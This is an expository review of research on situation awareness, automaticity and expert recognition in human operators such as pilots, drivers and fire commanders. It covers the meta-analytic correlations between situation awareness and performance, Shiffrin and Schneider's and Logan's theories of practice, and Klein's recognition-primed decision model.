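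With a partly different team, Bakdash (2021) then searched the literature systematically and found 678 correlations between SA and performance in 77 papers, covering ten measures of SA. The average was 0.26, and correlations in individual cases could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. They judged the link weak on average and suggested revising the major theories of SA. Yuan, Zhao and Jia (2026), in *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness*, combined 265 results from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and concluded that SA had a moderate positive association with task performance. The two verdicts, "weak" and "moderate", may differ mostly in wording, because a correlation of about 0.3 is "moderate" by a common convention. Only some of the 265 results concern performance, as the synthesis also covers seven factors that may influence SA.

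A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in measured SA account for about 7 per cent of the variation in performance (0.26 squared is about 0.07). If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 operators with above-median SA will also perform above the median, compared with 50 by chance. That figure would be about 70 if the correlation were at the top of its plausible range, and about 45 if it were at the bottom, where operators with better SA would perform slightly worse.

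Endsley has long held that SA makes good performance more likely without guaranteeing it, and a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with that. The true correlation may be stronger, because six questions and one simulated drive are imprecise measures of what someone knows and how well they drive. If the reliabilities of the two measures were 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, the standard correction for measurement error would raise 0.26 to about 0.40.

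A merely probabilistic link between SA and performance is compatible with almost any positive correlation, including 0.05. Mansikka and colleagues recall that the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that SA was immune to falsification, meaning that no result could count against it. The link becomes testable once a researcher says in advance which knowledge should affect which aspect of performance. For instance, one could predict that knowing about the person behind the bus will be related to braking before the bus but not to lane keeping on the motorway. If researchers decide afterwards which knowledge was relevant, they can explain away any disappointing result.

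Engineers sometimes choose between two displays by comparing SA scores alone, assuming that better SA will bring better performance. Because the average correlation is only 0.26 and the range is so wide, they need to measure performance as well. The correlations also do not show whether better SA causes better performance. Training may improve both, and good performance can make a situation easier to follow, as when a driver who keeps a long gap has more time to look around.

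### A curve among fighter pilots

A correlation measures how closely two things follow a straight line, so it can understate a curved relationship. Mansikka and colleagues looked for a curved relationship in simulated air combat. Thirty-nine F/A-18 pilots flew missions in groups of four, called flights, against computer-controlled opponents. Some missions had a full datalink, which automatically shares information between the aircraft and with the ground controller. In others, the datalink worked only between the aircraft or not at all, so the pilots had to rely more on radio to understand the situation.

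The researchers measured SA after each mission instead of freezing the simulation. An instructor replayed a recording, stopped at critical moments and asked the pilots what they had known. For each fact, such as the position of an enemy aircraft, the instructor gave each pilot 1 or 0 at each level of SA, so a flight could score from 0 to 4. The average score fell from 3.54 with the full datalink to 1.72 without it, and average losses rose from 0.40 to 0.97 aircraft per mission.

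Flights with more accurate SA lost fewer aircraft in every condition, but the benefit shrank as accuracy rose. The equation the researchers fitted to the missions with a partial datalink predicts about 1.6 losses at a score of 2, 0.7 at 2.5 and 0.2 at 3. With the full datalink, the curve accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in losses, far more than the 7 per cent that a correlation of 0.26 accounts for. If most participants in other studies were on the flat part of such a curve, differences in their SA would hardly have affected performance, and the correlations would have been low.

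One reason to be cautious about the 86 per cent is that it comes from only 15 flights, and a curve can follow 15 points closely partly by chance. Losses also cannot fall below zero, so the line had to flatten somewhere. In addition, the instructors had seen the recordings when they scored the pilots' SA. An instructor who knows that an enemy shot a pilot down may be more likely to conclude that the pilot was unaware of the threat, which would reintroduce some of the circularity that measurement was meant to remove.

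Unlike losses, kills were related to SA only in the missions with a full datalink. Without the datalink, every flight scored zero for projection (Level 3 SA), yet the flights shot down an average of 5.6 aircraft, compared with 6.4 with a full datalink. Either the pilots could fight effectively without foreseeing much, or the interviews failed to detect what they foresaw.

### "Loss of situation awareness" as a verdict

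Dekker objects mainly to how the concept is used outside the laboratory. US investigators used "loss of situation awareness" to explain why an airliner took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, an accident that killed 49 people. A British coroner used the phrase to describe an American fighter crew who attacked the wrong village in Afghanistan in 2007 and killed three British soldiers. According to Dekker, a ship's officer went to prison after a Canadian prosecutor successfully argued in 2013 that the officer had neglected his duty to maintain SA.

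Dekker argues that attributing an accident to "loss of SA" blames the operator without explaining anything. Saying that the Lexington crew lost SA means that they believed they were on one runway when they were on another, which was already known. An explanation would have to show why the wrong runway looked right to them, and the answer may lie in the signs, the lighting, the chart or the instructions they received. Once a report has named a mental failure as the cause, its readers have less reason to ask about these.

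In her 2015 review of the criticisms, Endsley defends the concept partly on the grounds that SA research has guided the design of displays and automated systems, as well as new forms of training. Designers who use this research ask what the operator could not see or understand, and then change the equipment. Her classification of errors and her account of the Cali crash can also help designers where they identify information that the operator was never given.

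The two positions are closer than they appear. Dekker's criticism applies when an investigator stops at the label, but Endsley's defence works if the investigator goes on to ask which information was missing and why. SAGAT cannot justify the label in an accident report, because it requires pausing a simulation to question the operators, and the crew at Lexington were on a real flight. The measured correlations are also too weak for an investigator to infer poor SA from a bad outcome. On the assumptions used above, an average correlation of 0.26 implies that about 42 of every 100 operators who perform worse than the median have better SA than the median. An investigator needs direct evidence of what the particular crew knew, such as their recorded conversation.

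### Awareness in a person or in a system

Stanton, Salmon and their colleagues agree with Dekker that blaming one person is a mistake, but they want to keep the concept of SA and apply it to the system instead of the individual. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker from this school, argues that systems, not people, lose SA. Stanton and colleagues define distributed SA as "activated knowledge for a specific task within a system", which people may hold and devices may capture. On this view, an airliner's SA includes the information in the pilots' minds, the instruments, the autopilot and the air traffic control centre. Researchers study distributed SA by mapping which person or device has which information and how it passes between them.

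They apply the idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the three tubes that measured airspeed, so the automated systems no longer had a correct speed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots did not know why it had disconnected or what control inputs were needed, and they did not realise that the aircraft had stalled and was falling rapidly. The wider account begins with the sensors and traces the loss of information from there to the crew, whereas an account of the pilots' SA alone would begin with their confusion.

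Flach's 2015 commentary, *Situation Awareness: Context Matters!*, leans toward the same view, treating mind and situation as parts of one system. Other researchers distinguish three places to look for SA, and *Is situation awareness all in the mind* assigns each to a discipline. Psychologists look in people's minds, engineers in the objects people use, and systems researchers in the interaction between the two.

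Endsley replies that devices have no awareness. A display is a source of SA, and information on it that the operator has not taken in is by definition not part of the operator's SA. She also thinks the distributed view is dangerous in practice, because a system might seem to have adequate SA as long as the necessary information is somewhere inside it. Her critics answer that she misreads them. They say they are interested in what emerges when people and devices work together, and that their maps should reveal when a fact never reaches the person who needs it.

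Part of this disagreement is about what "awareness" means, and evidence will not settle that part. Stanton and colleagues recommend choosing the model that suits the problem. A map of the whole system is better for finding where information was lost between a frozen sensor and a pilot, but less useful for predicting whether a pilot who has the right reading on the screen and half a minute to act will notice and understand it.

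## Automaticity: how practice makes a task automatic

Practice helps a pilot notice and understand an instrument reading in time. A student pilot may have to study the altimeter, while an instructor can take in the same reading at a glance while talking. Psychologists would call the instructor's performance automatic, but the word covers several properties.

### The marks of automaticity

People usually call a mental process automatic when it is fast, takes little effort, is hard to stop and runs without much awareness of how it works. *Automaticity* (Moors, 2016), a review that builds on Moors's earlier work with De Houwer, defines each of these features separately. A process is fast if it takes little time, and efficient if it uses little attention. It is uncontrolled if it starts unintentionally or continues when the person wants to stop it. It is unconscious if the person is unaware of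 what triggered it, its result, or the transition from one to the other.

These marks often occur together, but not always. Reading, for example, is hard to stop, yet it still depends on attention. When the word BLUE appears in red ink, people are slower to name the ink colour because they read the word without meaning to. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) describes an experiment by Kahneman and Henik in which people saw one coloured word and one black word and named the colour of the coloured one. The word BLUE interfered much more when it was the coloured word, which people were attending to, than when it was the black word. Skilled typing is fast and takes little thought, but typists can often stop within a keystroke of an error or a signal.

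Researchers have listed between three and twelve properties of automaticity, and Moors recommends that they always specify which one they mean. Efficiency is the most important for operators because it should leave attention free. Speed alone is poor evidence of efficiency, because a driver who brakes quickly may have been concentrating hard on the car in front.

Automaticity is also a matter of degree, and other conditions can make up for a lack of attention. In one experiment that Moors cites, an unattended stimulus needed 50 per cent more contrast than an attended one. A pilot may therefore notice a bright warning light effortlessly because the light is bright rather than because of practice. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how experienced and inexperienced pilots respond to the same light.

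Automatic behaviour can still serve a goal. A driver who brakes for a red light without deciding to is acting on the goal of getting home safely. Brian Anderson (2018) points out that most experiments on attention are based on the assumption that goal-directed behaviour is voluntary, so their designs do little to account for automaticity.

### Consistent and varied practice

Some processes, such as blinking, are automatic from birth. Others become automatic only through certain kinds of practice. The best-known evidence comes from search experiments that Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin published in two papers in 1977. The second paper, *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing* (Shiffrin and Schneider, 1977), reviews the search task and extends it.

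Before each trial, the participant memorises one to four characters. Twenty frames then flash past in immediate succession, each containing up to four characters. The participant must respond to any memorised character (a target) and ignore all others (distractors). Half the trials contain one target, and the rest contain none.

In consistent mapping, a given stimulus always requires the same response, so a character that is a target on one trial is never a distractor on another. In varied mapping, characters change roles from trial to trial. The table shows two successive trials of each kind.

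| Practice | Trial | Characters to look for | Distractors | Target shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent mapping | 1 | 7, 4, 8, 1 | K, G, J, C, M | 4 |
| Consistent mapping | 2 | 2, 5, 8, 3 | C, H, F, L, D | None |
| Varied mapping | 1 | M, J, D, G | C, F, H, K, L | D |
| Varied mapping | 2 | C, J, K, H | L, G, D, F, M | None |

In the consistent condition, the participant looks for different digits on each trial, but digits are always targets and letters are always distractors. In the varied condition, the participant must respond to the letter D on the first trial and ignore it on the second.

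With varied mapping, people did much worse when they had more characters to remember or more on the screen. Shiffrin and Schneider attribute this to controlled processing, which is slow, needs attention and can be changed at will. In their model, the person compares everything on the screen with one memorised character, then switches to the next and starts again. With four characters in memory and two on the screen, this can take eight comparisons, and the next frame may arrive before the person has finished.

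With consistent mapping, the number of characters made almost no difference, and every consistent condition was easier than the easiest varied one. The researchers concluded that the practised targets had come to attract attention by themselves, so people no longer needed to compare the characters one by one. They call this automatic detection.

Much of what an operator sees is consistently mapped, such as a red traffic light, which always means stop. The radio messages that Pew described are closer to varied mapping, since a message to another aircraft is usually irrelevant but occasionally important. If the laboratory results carry over, years of practice should do less to automate a pilot's sorting of radio messages than a driver's response to traffic lights.

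### Swapping the targets and distractors

To find out how firmly automatic detection takes hold, Shiffrin and Schneider trained four new participants. Two looked for consonants from the first half of the alphabet among consonants from the second half, and the other two did the reverse. On each trial they memorised four letters, then looked for them in a series of frames that each showed two letters for 200 milliseconds.

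Over the first 1,500 trials, the share of targets that participants detected rose from just over 50 per cent to about 90 per cent. False alarms, in which they reported a target that was not there, fell from about 12 per cent to 3 per cent. The participants said they kept rehearsing the memorised letters for roughly the first 600 trials and later only glanced at them. The researchers then shortened the frames to 120 milliseconds for another 600 trials, and by the end the participants were detecting about 82 per cent of targets. The researchers estimated that participants using controlled search would have needed frames of 600 to 800 milliseconds to do as well.

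After these 2,100 trials, the researchers swapped the targets and distractors, told the participants that they had done so, and went back to 200-millisecond frames. Detection fell well below its level in the first trials, before any practice. The participants needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90 per cent, compared with about 900 the first time.

If the participants had only lost the benefit of their practice, they would have done about as well as beginners. Shiffrin and Schneider explain the extra loss by supposing that the old targets still attracted attention after they became distractors. Another of their experiments supports this. People became much worse at detecting a real target when a former target appeared at the same moment in a position they had been told to ignore.

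The researchers also swapped the targets and distractors for people who had already done about 20,000 trials, some searching for digits among consonants and others for consonants among digits. All the participants predicted that the swap would make no difference, but on trials with two targets, their detection of both fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent. They showed no appreciable sign of automatic detection even after nearly 4,000 further trials with the new mapping. In the varied-mapping condition, the same people changed from one kind of character to the other with almost no loss.

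The experiment had only four participants, but each completed 4,500 trials and the fall in performance was large. The greater difficulty is applying the result outside the laboratory, because the experiment swapped everything relevant with everything irrelevant, and few jobs change so completely. Smaller reversals do happen, as when a driver gets into a car whose indicator and wiper stalks have changed places. The experiment suggests that telling the driver about the change may not be enough, since the participants knew about the swap and still could not simply ignore what they had learned.

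### Consistency or categories

The first of the two 1977 papers had a design weakness. In the consistent condition, people searched for digits among letters or letters among digits, while in the varied condition all the characters were of one kind. The consistent condition may therefore have been easier because digits are easy to tell from letters, not because of consistent practice. Shiffrin and Schneider acknowledged this in the second paper. They also noted other researchers' finding that when targets and distractors came from different categories, the number of characters had little effect after only a little practice. They could not tell whether automatic detection or a more efficient controlled search was responsible.

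Swapping the digits and consonants helps to separate the two explanations. The two categories were as different after the swap as before it, yet performance fell sharply, so a difference in category is not enough to produce automatic detection.

A further experiment showed that people need not learn letters as a group before they can come to detect them automatically. Four new participants practised with varied mapping for 24 sessions of about an hour each. In one condition, eight consonants formed two fixed groups of four, and either group could supply the targets on a given trial. People eventually searched just as well for four letters as for two, apparently by looking for any member of the group. In the other condition, the letters mixed freely, so there were no groups to learn. The researchers then introduced consistent mapping. Within four sessions, participants detected both targets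 in over 95 per cent of two-target trials with the grouped letters and over 90 per cent with the mixed ones.

These experiments answer the objection about digits and letters fairly well, but they do not establish what the participants had learned. Patricia Cheng argued in 1985 that practice might have led people to reorganise the task rather than to perform the original search automatically. The finding that the number of characters no longer matters also does not by itself show that the search needs no attention, because a person who had found a better method would also be less affected by that number and could still be concentrating on the task.

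### A race between memories

Logan compares the development of automaticity to the way children learn addition. At first a child works out 4 + 3 by counting, which is slow but reliable. After meeting the same sum many times, the child remembers that the answer is 7 without counting. This explanation does not assume that practice reduces the need for attention.

In Logan's instance theory, a beginner starts with a general method that is good enough for the task, such as counting. Each time the person attends to a problem, they store a separate memory trace of that encounter, including the goal, the interpretation and the response. Attending to the same problem again retrieves the earlier traces. He defines performance as automatic when the person responds with a remembered solution instead of working one out.

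The time it takes to retrieve a trace varies at random. Logan describes the process as a race in which all the traces and the general method start together, and the person responds with whichever answer comes first. Each encounter adds another trace, so the general method finishes first less and less often. In his computer simulations, it finished first 21 per cent of the time after 16 encounters and 16 per cent after 32, averaged over all conditions.

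In this theory, practice speeds up neither the general method nor the retrieval of a typical trace. People get faster only because they have more traces, and the fastest of many retrievals is likely to be faster than the fastest of a few. Similarly, the average roll of one die is 3.5, but if a player rolls two dice and counts only the lower number, the average is about 2.5. It falls to about 1.8 with four dice and 1.3 with eight. Each extra die is another chance to roll a lower number, but that chance shrinks as the lowest number so far falls.

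Practice shows the same pattern of large early gains and small later ones in tasks from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems. Psychologists usually describe it with an equation known as the power law of practice:

RT = a + bN<sup>−c</sup>

Logan (1992) defines the terms in *Shapes of Reaction-Time Distributions and Shapes of Learning Curves*. *RT* is the time a response takes, and *N* is the amount of practice, such as the number of encounters with an item. The constant *a* is the limit below which practice cannot reduce *RT*, and it includes the time needed to see the item and move a finger. The constant *b* is the difference between the starting time and *a*. The learning rate, *c*, usually lies between 0.25 and 1.

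Suppose a trainee is learning to identify a warning symbol, with a = 0.4 seconds, b = 1.2 seconds and c = 0.5. Multiplying by N to the power −0.5 is the same as dividing by the square root of N.

| Encounters (N) | Part that practice can reduce (1.2 ÷ √N) | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 s | 1.60 s |
| 4 | 0.60 s | 1.00 s |
| 16 | 0.30 s | 0.70 s |
| 100 | 0.12 s | 0.52 s |

The trainee saves 0.9 seconds between the first encounter and the sixteenth, but only another 0.18 seconds between the sixteenth and the hundredth.

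The race between traces leads to this equation if retrieval times follow a Weibull distribution, a family of curves that includes some shaped much like typical response-time distributions. Let t be the time beyond the fixed limit a. The probability that a person has not yet retrieved a given trace by time t is exp(−(t/s)<sup>k</sup>), where s sets the scale of the times and k the shape of the curve. For N independent traces, the probability that the person has retrieved none of them is this expression raised to the power N, or exp(−N(t/s)<sup>k</sup>). Multiplying s by N<sup>−1/k</sup> in the original expression gives the same result. The whole distribution, including its average, therefore shrinks by that factor, so c equals 1/k. In the trainee's case, c = 0.5 corresponds to k = 2.

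Because the whole distribution shrinks, response times should also become less variable, and their standard deviation should fall with the same exponent as their average. Other theories of skill had not predicted this. Logan tested it by asking people to decide whether four-letter strings were English words. Averages and standard deviations both fell as he expected. People also became much faster on strings they had seen before but only slightly faster on new ones, as they should if they were remembering particular strings.

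In another task, people checked equations such as A + 2 = C by counting through the alphabet, and each step typically added 400 to 500 milliseconds. After 12 sessions, in which each equation appeared 72 times, the number of steps hardly affected how long they took, so they had evidently stopped counting. When they then received equations from the half of the alphabet they had not practised, each step again added about 400 milliseconds.

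### Less need for attention, or more knowledge

Many psychologists before Logan held that beginners are slow because attention is scarce, and that a task becomes automatic as it requires less attention. Logan argued that beginners are slow because they do not yet know the answers and have to work them out. In his account, experts may have no more attention than beginners and no more efficient way of calculating, but they remember more solutions.

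The two accounts differ on what happens when someone does two things at once. If practice reduces the need for attention, a practised task should interfere less with any other task that needs attention. Logan instead expects practice to change which tasks interfere. A child who has stopped counting to add will no longer be disturbed by a second task that involves counting, but might be disturbed by one that involves remembering. Experimenters could easily overlook this, because they tend to choose a second task that disrupts the beginner's method. If this holds for operators, a practised skill may leave them free for some tasks and not for others, so a driver who can easily chat while steering may find some other tasks harder to do at the same time.

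Attention remains important in Logan's theory because it triggers retrieval. A driver may have stored thousands of encounters with a road sign, but those memories may be of little use if the driver does not attend to the sign this time.

Logan also uses the theory to explain why people remember so little of what they do automatically. Drivers sometimes find that they have pulled away from a traffic light and changed gear with no memory of doing so. Logan thinks they stored a trace as usual but cannot pick it out from the many similar ones. If he is right, this is one reason SAGAT could underrate a practised driver.

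The accounts are partly compatible. Logan accepts that practised targets can attract attention in visual search, where a person has to find an item among others, but argues that stored solutions are enough in tasks without such search. Many operators do both kinds of work. For example, a power plant technician has to notice the one abnormal gauge on a panel and then know what it indicates.

Moors objects that Logan built his explanation into his definition. If "automatic" means "retrieved from memory", then no evidence could show that a person applies a rule automatically, however quickly and effortlessly they do it. Memory retrieval and rule application are difficult to tell apart in practice, and Logan himself says there are no accepted criteria for deciding whether a response comes from memory.

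### A bend in the learning curve

Logan's data did not always follow the smooth curve that the power law describes. On the hardest alphabet problems, which required five steps, people began to improve faster after about 24 encounters. Several said they had deliberately memorised those problems, and Logan suggested that they had switched to a more efficient way of remembering.

In *Bending the Power Law*, Rickard (1997) expected such a bend when people switch from calculating answers to remembering them. He taught students an invented operation, #. To solve 4 # 17, they subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added 17 to get 31. They practised 12 problems 90 times each over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they reported whether they had calculated the answer or remembered it. By about the sixtieth round, they were remembering nearly all the answers.

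The response times of the 18 students who made this change followed a power curve fairly closely when Rickard analysed the calculated and remembered answers separately, but not when the two were combined. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that calculating always takes 5 seconds and remembering always takes 1.5 seconds. If a student goes from calculating 60 per cent of the answers to calculating 20 per cent, the average time falls steeply, from 3.6 seconds to 2.2 seconds, even though neither method has become faster.

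Another student kept calculating almost to the end. His times followed a smooth power curve, and he went from being among the fastest at the start to being the slowest at the end. His calculation became faster with practice, which is hard to reconcile with Logan's assumption that the general method stays the same. The prediction about variability also failed. In 16 of the 18 students who switched, the average time fell with a steeper exponent than the standard deviation.

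Rickard concluded that people use only one of the two ways of answering at a time. In his theory, calculating and remembering compete at the start of each problem, and limits on attention then allow the person to complete only one of them. This brings attention back into an explanation based on memory. It also suggests that someone who tries to remember an answer and fails has to begin calculating late, whereas in Logan's race the calculation would already be under way.

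The evidence against a single power curve is stronger than the evidence for Rickard's alternative. His equations and Logan's both accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the data, but his needed nine adjustable parameters and Logan's needed five. His equations did, however, remove the systematic deviations from the curve. Dividing the answers by strategy also relies on students knowing how they arrived at each one, and the evidence of what happens without a change of strategy comes from only one student.

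### What carries over to a new situation

The instance theory predicts that someone who meets an unfamiliar problem has no traces to retrieve and must fall back on the general method. The alphabet experiment fits this prediction, and so does the test that Rickard gave his students after their practice. They made errors on about 2 per cent of the problems they had practised and on 28 per cent of new ones. They also made errors on 25 per cent of practised problems that he reversed by giving the answer and leaving out the second number, as in 4 # __ = 31.

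The attention account's predictions depend on what has become automatic. If practice makes a general procedure less demanding, the benefit should extend to new cases that require the same procedure. Shiffrin and Schneider, however, tie automatic detection to the stimuli people have practised with. In their version, an unfamiliar stimulus requires controlled processing, and when a familiar stimulus changes meaning, a practised person can do worse than a beginner.

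Moors allows for both kinds of learning. Repeating a procedure on the same items makes people faster with those items, while repeating it on different items strengthens the procedure itself. By this reasoning, a trainee pilot who lands at twenty airports should be better prepared for an unfamiliar runway than one who makes the same number of landings at a single airport, even if the second trainee looks more fluent at that airport.

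The instance theory is less able to explain performance in situations that are similar, but not identical, to earlier ones. In Logan's 1988 version, two different stimuli leave separate traces, however similar they are. No driver approaches exactly the same arrangement of buses, cars and pedestrians twice, so the theory, taken literally, implies that driving could never become automatic. Logan recognised that the theory would have to take account of similarity. He also had to explain an experiment by Schneider and Fisk, in which people who had practised searching for members of a category kept 60 to 90 per cent of the benefit with members they had not seen before.

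His tentative answer is that people may store an event under a more general description than the experimenter has in mind. Someone who judges whether a trout is a fish may store the event as another encounter with a fish rather than a first encounter with a trout. Similarly, a driver on an unfamiliar street could draw on hundreds of earlier encounters with people stepping out from behind parked vehicles. This makes the theory more plausible for real work but harder to test, because a researcher must know how people have classified their experience to predict what will carry over. It also means that people could respond quickly and confidently, but inappropriately, to a situation that only superficially resembles earlier ones.

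## How experienced operators recognise situations

In Endsley's model, operators use mental models, schemas and scripts to apply their experience to new scenes. A mental model is general knowledge of how something works. A schema is a remembered prototype of one kind of situation, such as a passenger about to cross in front of a stopped bus. A script is a sequence of actions stored with a schema, in this case easing off the accelerator, checking the mirror and getting ready to brake.

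### From cues to action

An operator recognises a situation by matching a few critical cues to stored schemas. Endsley and Jones describe this as finding the best fit, so the situation need not be identical to an earlier one. Their example is a fighter pilot who sees several aircraft approaching. The pilot knows from a mental model of air combat that other aircraft matter, and uses certain cues to identify these as enemy fighters in a particular arrangement (Level 1 SA). The pilot recognises the arrangement as a known formation (Level 2 SA), and can then predict how the fighters are likely to attack, given the position and heading of his or her own aircraft (Level 3 SA). The pilot also has a script for that formation, a prescribed set of evasive manoeuvres, and begins to fly it.

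The match also supplies default values. If the formation normally has four aircraft and only three are visible, the pilot can assume the fourth is behind the cloud.

Recognition also reduces the load on working memory. Suppose a pilot needs to know the position, heading and speed of four aircraft. Those twelve facts are far more than working memory can hold separately. A pilot who recognises the formation can hold it as a single chunk and retrieve its meaning and usual next moves from long-term memory. A pilot without the schema has to compare the facts, draw a conclusion and predict what will follow, all in working memory.

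Even experts carry some of the load, because they still have to relate the usual attack to the current positions. When no schema fits, they have to use their mental model to work out what an unfamiliar formation might do.

Most of the pilots the US Air Force lost in the air war over Vietnam went down during their first ten missions. Endsley and Jones think these pilots had not yet developed the schemas and mental models they needed. The Air Force later set up training programmes such as Red Flag, in which crews could develop them without the losses of real combat. The early losses fit this explanation but do not prove it. Pilots who were less able from the start would also tend to be shot down early, so the survivors would look better even if nobody had learned anything.

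### Chess positions

Chess provides better evidence that recognition relieves working memory. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Herbert Simon showed positions from real games to a master, a strong club player and a beginner, who saw each position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly at the first attempt, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three placed only a few correctly, and the master did no better than the others.

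Chase and Simon concluded that the chess master saw familiar groups of pieces, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one chunk. The master's advantage disappeared on random boards, which would not have happened if it came from a larger working memory.

The study had only three players, and later work has modified its second result. Gobet and Simon reviewed similar experiments in 1996 and found that strong players generally keep a small advantage on random positions, possibly because even a random board may contain a few familiar patterns by chance. But most of the experts' advantage depends on the pieces being arranged as they would be in a real game.

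Klein (1997), in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance*, describes an experiment on how chess players choose moves, which is different from remembering positions. Sixteen players, some mediocre and some very strong, thought aloud about four positions, and the researchers noted the first move each player mentioned in each position. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves worth playing, so random choice would pick a good move about 16 per cent of the time. The players' first moves were among those 20 in 41 of 64 cases, or 64 per cent. The first move to come to mind was therefore often a good one. Random choice is a low standard, however, since anyone who plays regularly will pass over moves that give away pieces.

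Klein also reports a comparison of tournament chess, where players had about 2.6 minutes per move, with blitz chess, where they had about six seconds. In blitz, the blunder rate rose from 11 to 25 per cent among middling players but stayed at 7 or 8 per cent among experts. Six seconds leaves little time to compare moves, so the experts were presumably relying on recognition.

### Fire commanders

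The psychologist Gary Klein began this line of research by studying the officers who direct firefighters at the scene of a fire. In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 of these officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about difficult incidents. The officers hardly ever described themselves as choosing between options, although the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices.

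Klein and his colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model to explain this. In the simplest case, a commander recognises the situation as typical and so knows which cues to watch, what to expect, which goals are reasonable and what action is usual. The commander then takes that action. In a less clear case, or when something contradicts the commander's expectations, the commander first has to work out what is happening. In a third kind of case, the commander recognises the situation but imagines carrying out the usual action before ordering it. If the commander foresees a problem, they adjust the plan or turn to the next most typical action. In all three cases, commanders consider options one at a time and take the first that will work instead of looking for the best.

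The researchers found 156 points where a commander could have acted in more than one way. Twenty-two of these came from a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with.

| How the commander arrived at the action | Other incidents | Pumping station | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised the situation | 117 (87%) | 10 (45%) | 127 (81%) |
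| Compared two or more options | 10 (7%) | 8 (36%) | 18 (12%) |
| Devised a new option | 7 (5%) | 4 (18%) | 11 (7%) |

In all but three of the 127 cases, the commanders recognised a type of situation rather than a particular earlier fire. They had apparently merged their memories of hundreds of house fires into a prototype. The model would predict the lower figure for the pumping station, since nobody can recognise a kind of fire they have never met. But the commanders there also had more time and made many of the decisions in groups, which may have encouraged them to compare options.

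A schema can also help when it fails to match. One officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, and the house was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues suggest he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water did not match the usual pattern.

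The evidence is limited because the researchers inferred many of their classifications from the interviews and did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision alike. A commander might also have briefly considered another option and forgotten it by the interview. However, the interviewers asked about deliberate comparison first and turned to other explanations only when the commander could not describe one, which should have made their result less likely. The researchers studied how commanders decide but did not score the quality of the decisions, and some of the incidents included errors of judgement.

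### Naval officers

Kaempf, Miller and Wolf (1993), in *Decision Making in the AEGIS Combat Information Center*, used a similar interview method with 31 experienced personnel from US Navy cruisers. The combat information center is the room where a ship's crew tracks aircraft and other vessels and decides whether they are a threat. The researchers identified 183 decisions in 14 real incidents. Of these, 103 (56 per cent) were about what was happening, and most of the rest were about what to do.

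The officers decided what was happening either by matching features of the situation to a known type or by building a story to explain those features. According to Klein, who worked on the study, they used feature matching in 87 per cent of these cases and story building in 12 per cent. In one story, an unidentified aircraft was flying erratically because it was a lost helicopter looking for its carrier. Klein says story building was still the key part of the decision making in several incidents.

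The officers generated 95 per cent of their options for action by recognition and compared options in only 5 per cent of the decisions. Endsley and Jones apply the 95 per cent to all 183 decisions, but Kaempf and colleagues report it only for options for action. In Klein's breakdown of 78 decisions about action, the officer adopted the recognised option without deliberately evaluating it in 78 per cent of cases and first imagined how it would turn out in 18 per cent.

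These figures also depend on what people remembered afterwards. Klein cites another study that reduces this problem, in which Randel and colleagues (1994) questioned electronic warfare technicians during a simulated task. The technicians compared options in only two of 38 decisions.

### Drivers

Researchers can test what drivers recognise by showing them films of real roads. In a hazard-prediction test, the film cuts to a black screen just as a hazard starts to develop, and the participant says what will happen next. This is much like a Level 3 question in SAGAT. In the bus stop example, the film might end as the feet reach the front of the bus, and the correct answer would be that a pedestrian is about to step out.

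*Hazard Prediction Discriminates between Novice and Experienced Drivers* (Crundall, 2016) reports three experiments of this kind, and the experienced drivers predicted more accurately than the novices in all of them. The test separated the two groups better when the clue to the hazard was less obvious, which makes sense if the experienced drivers were using schemas. Almost anyone can predict what a pedestrian striding towards the kerb will do, but a driver will recognise an ice-cream van as a warning only if they expect children to run to it.

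Ventsislavova, Crundall and colleagues (2019) tested more than 300 drivers in China, Spain and the United Kingdom to compare the hazard-prediction test with the older hazard-perception test, in which people press a button as soon as they see a hazard. Experienced drivers did better than inexperienced ones on the prediction test, but the hazard-perception test did not separate the groups. One likely reason is that pressing the button depends partly on how dangerous a person thinks the situation is. Experienced drivers may see a pedestrian early but not press the button because they are confident of stopping in time.

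The tests are good evidence that drivers with more experience are better at Level 3 SA, although these drivers also tend to be older. The tests do not show how much attention they need for this, because a person watching a film does not have to steer.

### When recognition deserves trust

A person can recognise a situation instantly and still be wrong. Klein had mostly studied experts whose intuitions worked well, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for his research on errors in intuitive judgement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they set out to find where they disagreed, but agreed on two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be regular enough for present cues to predict what will happen, and the person must have had the opportunity to learn those regularities. In practice, learning them takes plenty of experience with prompt, clear feedback.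 A roulette player gets immediate feedback on every spin but cannot learn to predict the wheel, because the results follow no pattern. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of being right.

Ordinary building fires meet both conditions fairly well. Fire obeys physical laws, and commanders can infer much about its behaviour from its smoke, colour and heat. Feedback is also often quick. At a fire in a plastics factory, one of the commanders in Klein's study knew that the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds if the water was reaching the source. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was further inside. A commander who gets such feedback at many fires has good grounds to trust their judgement of the next one.

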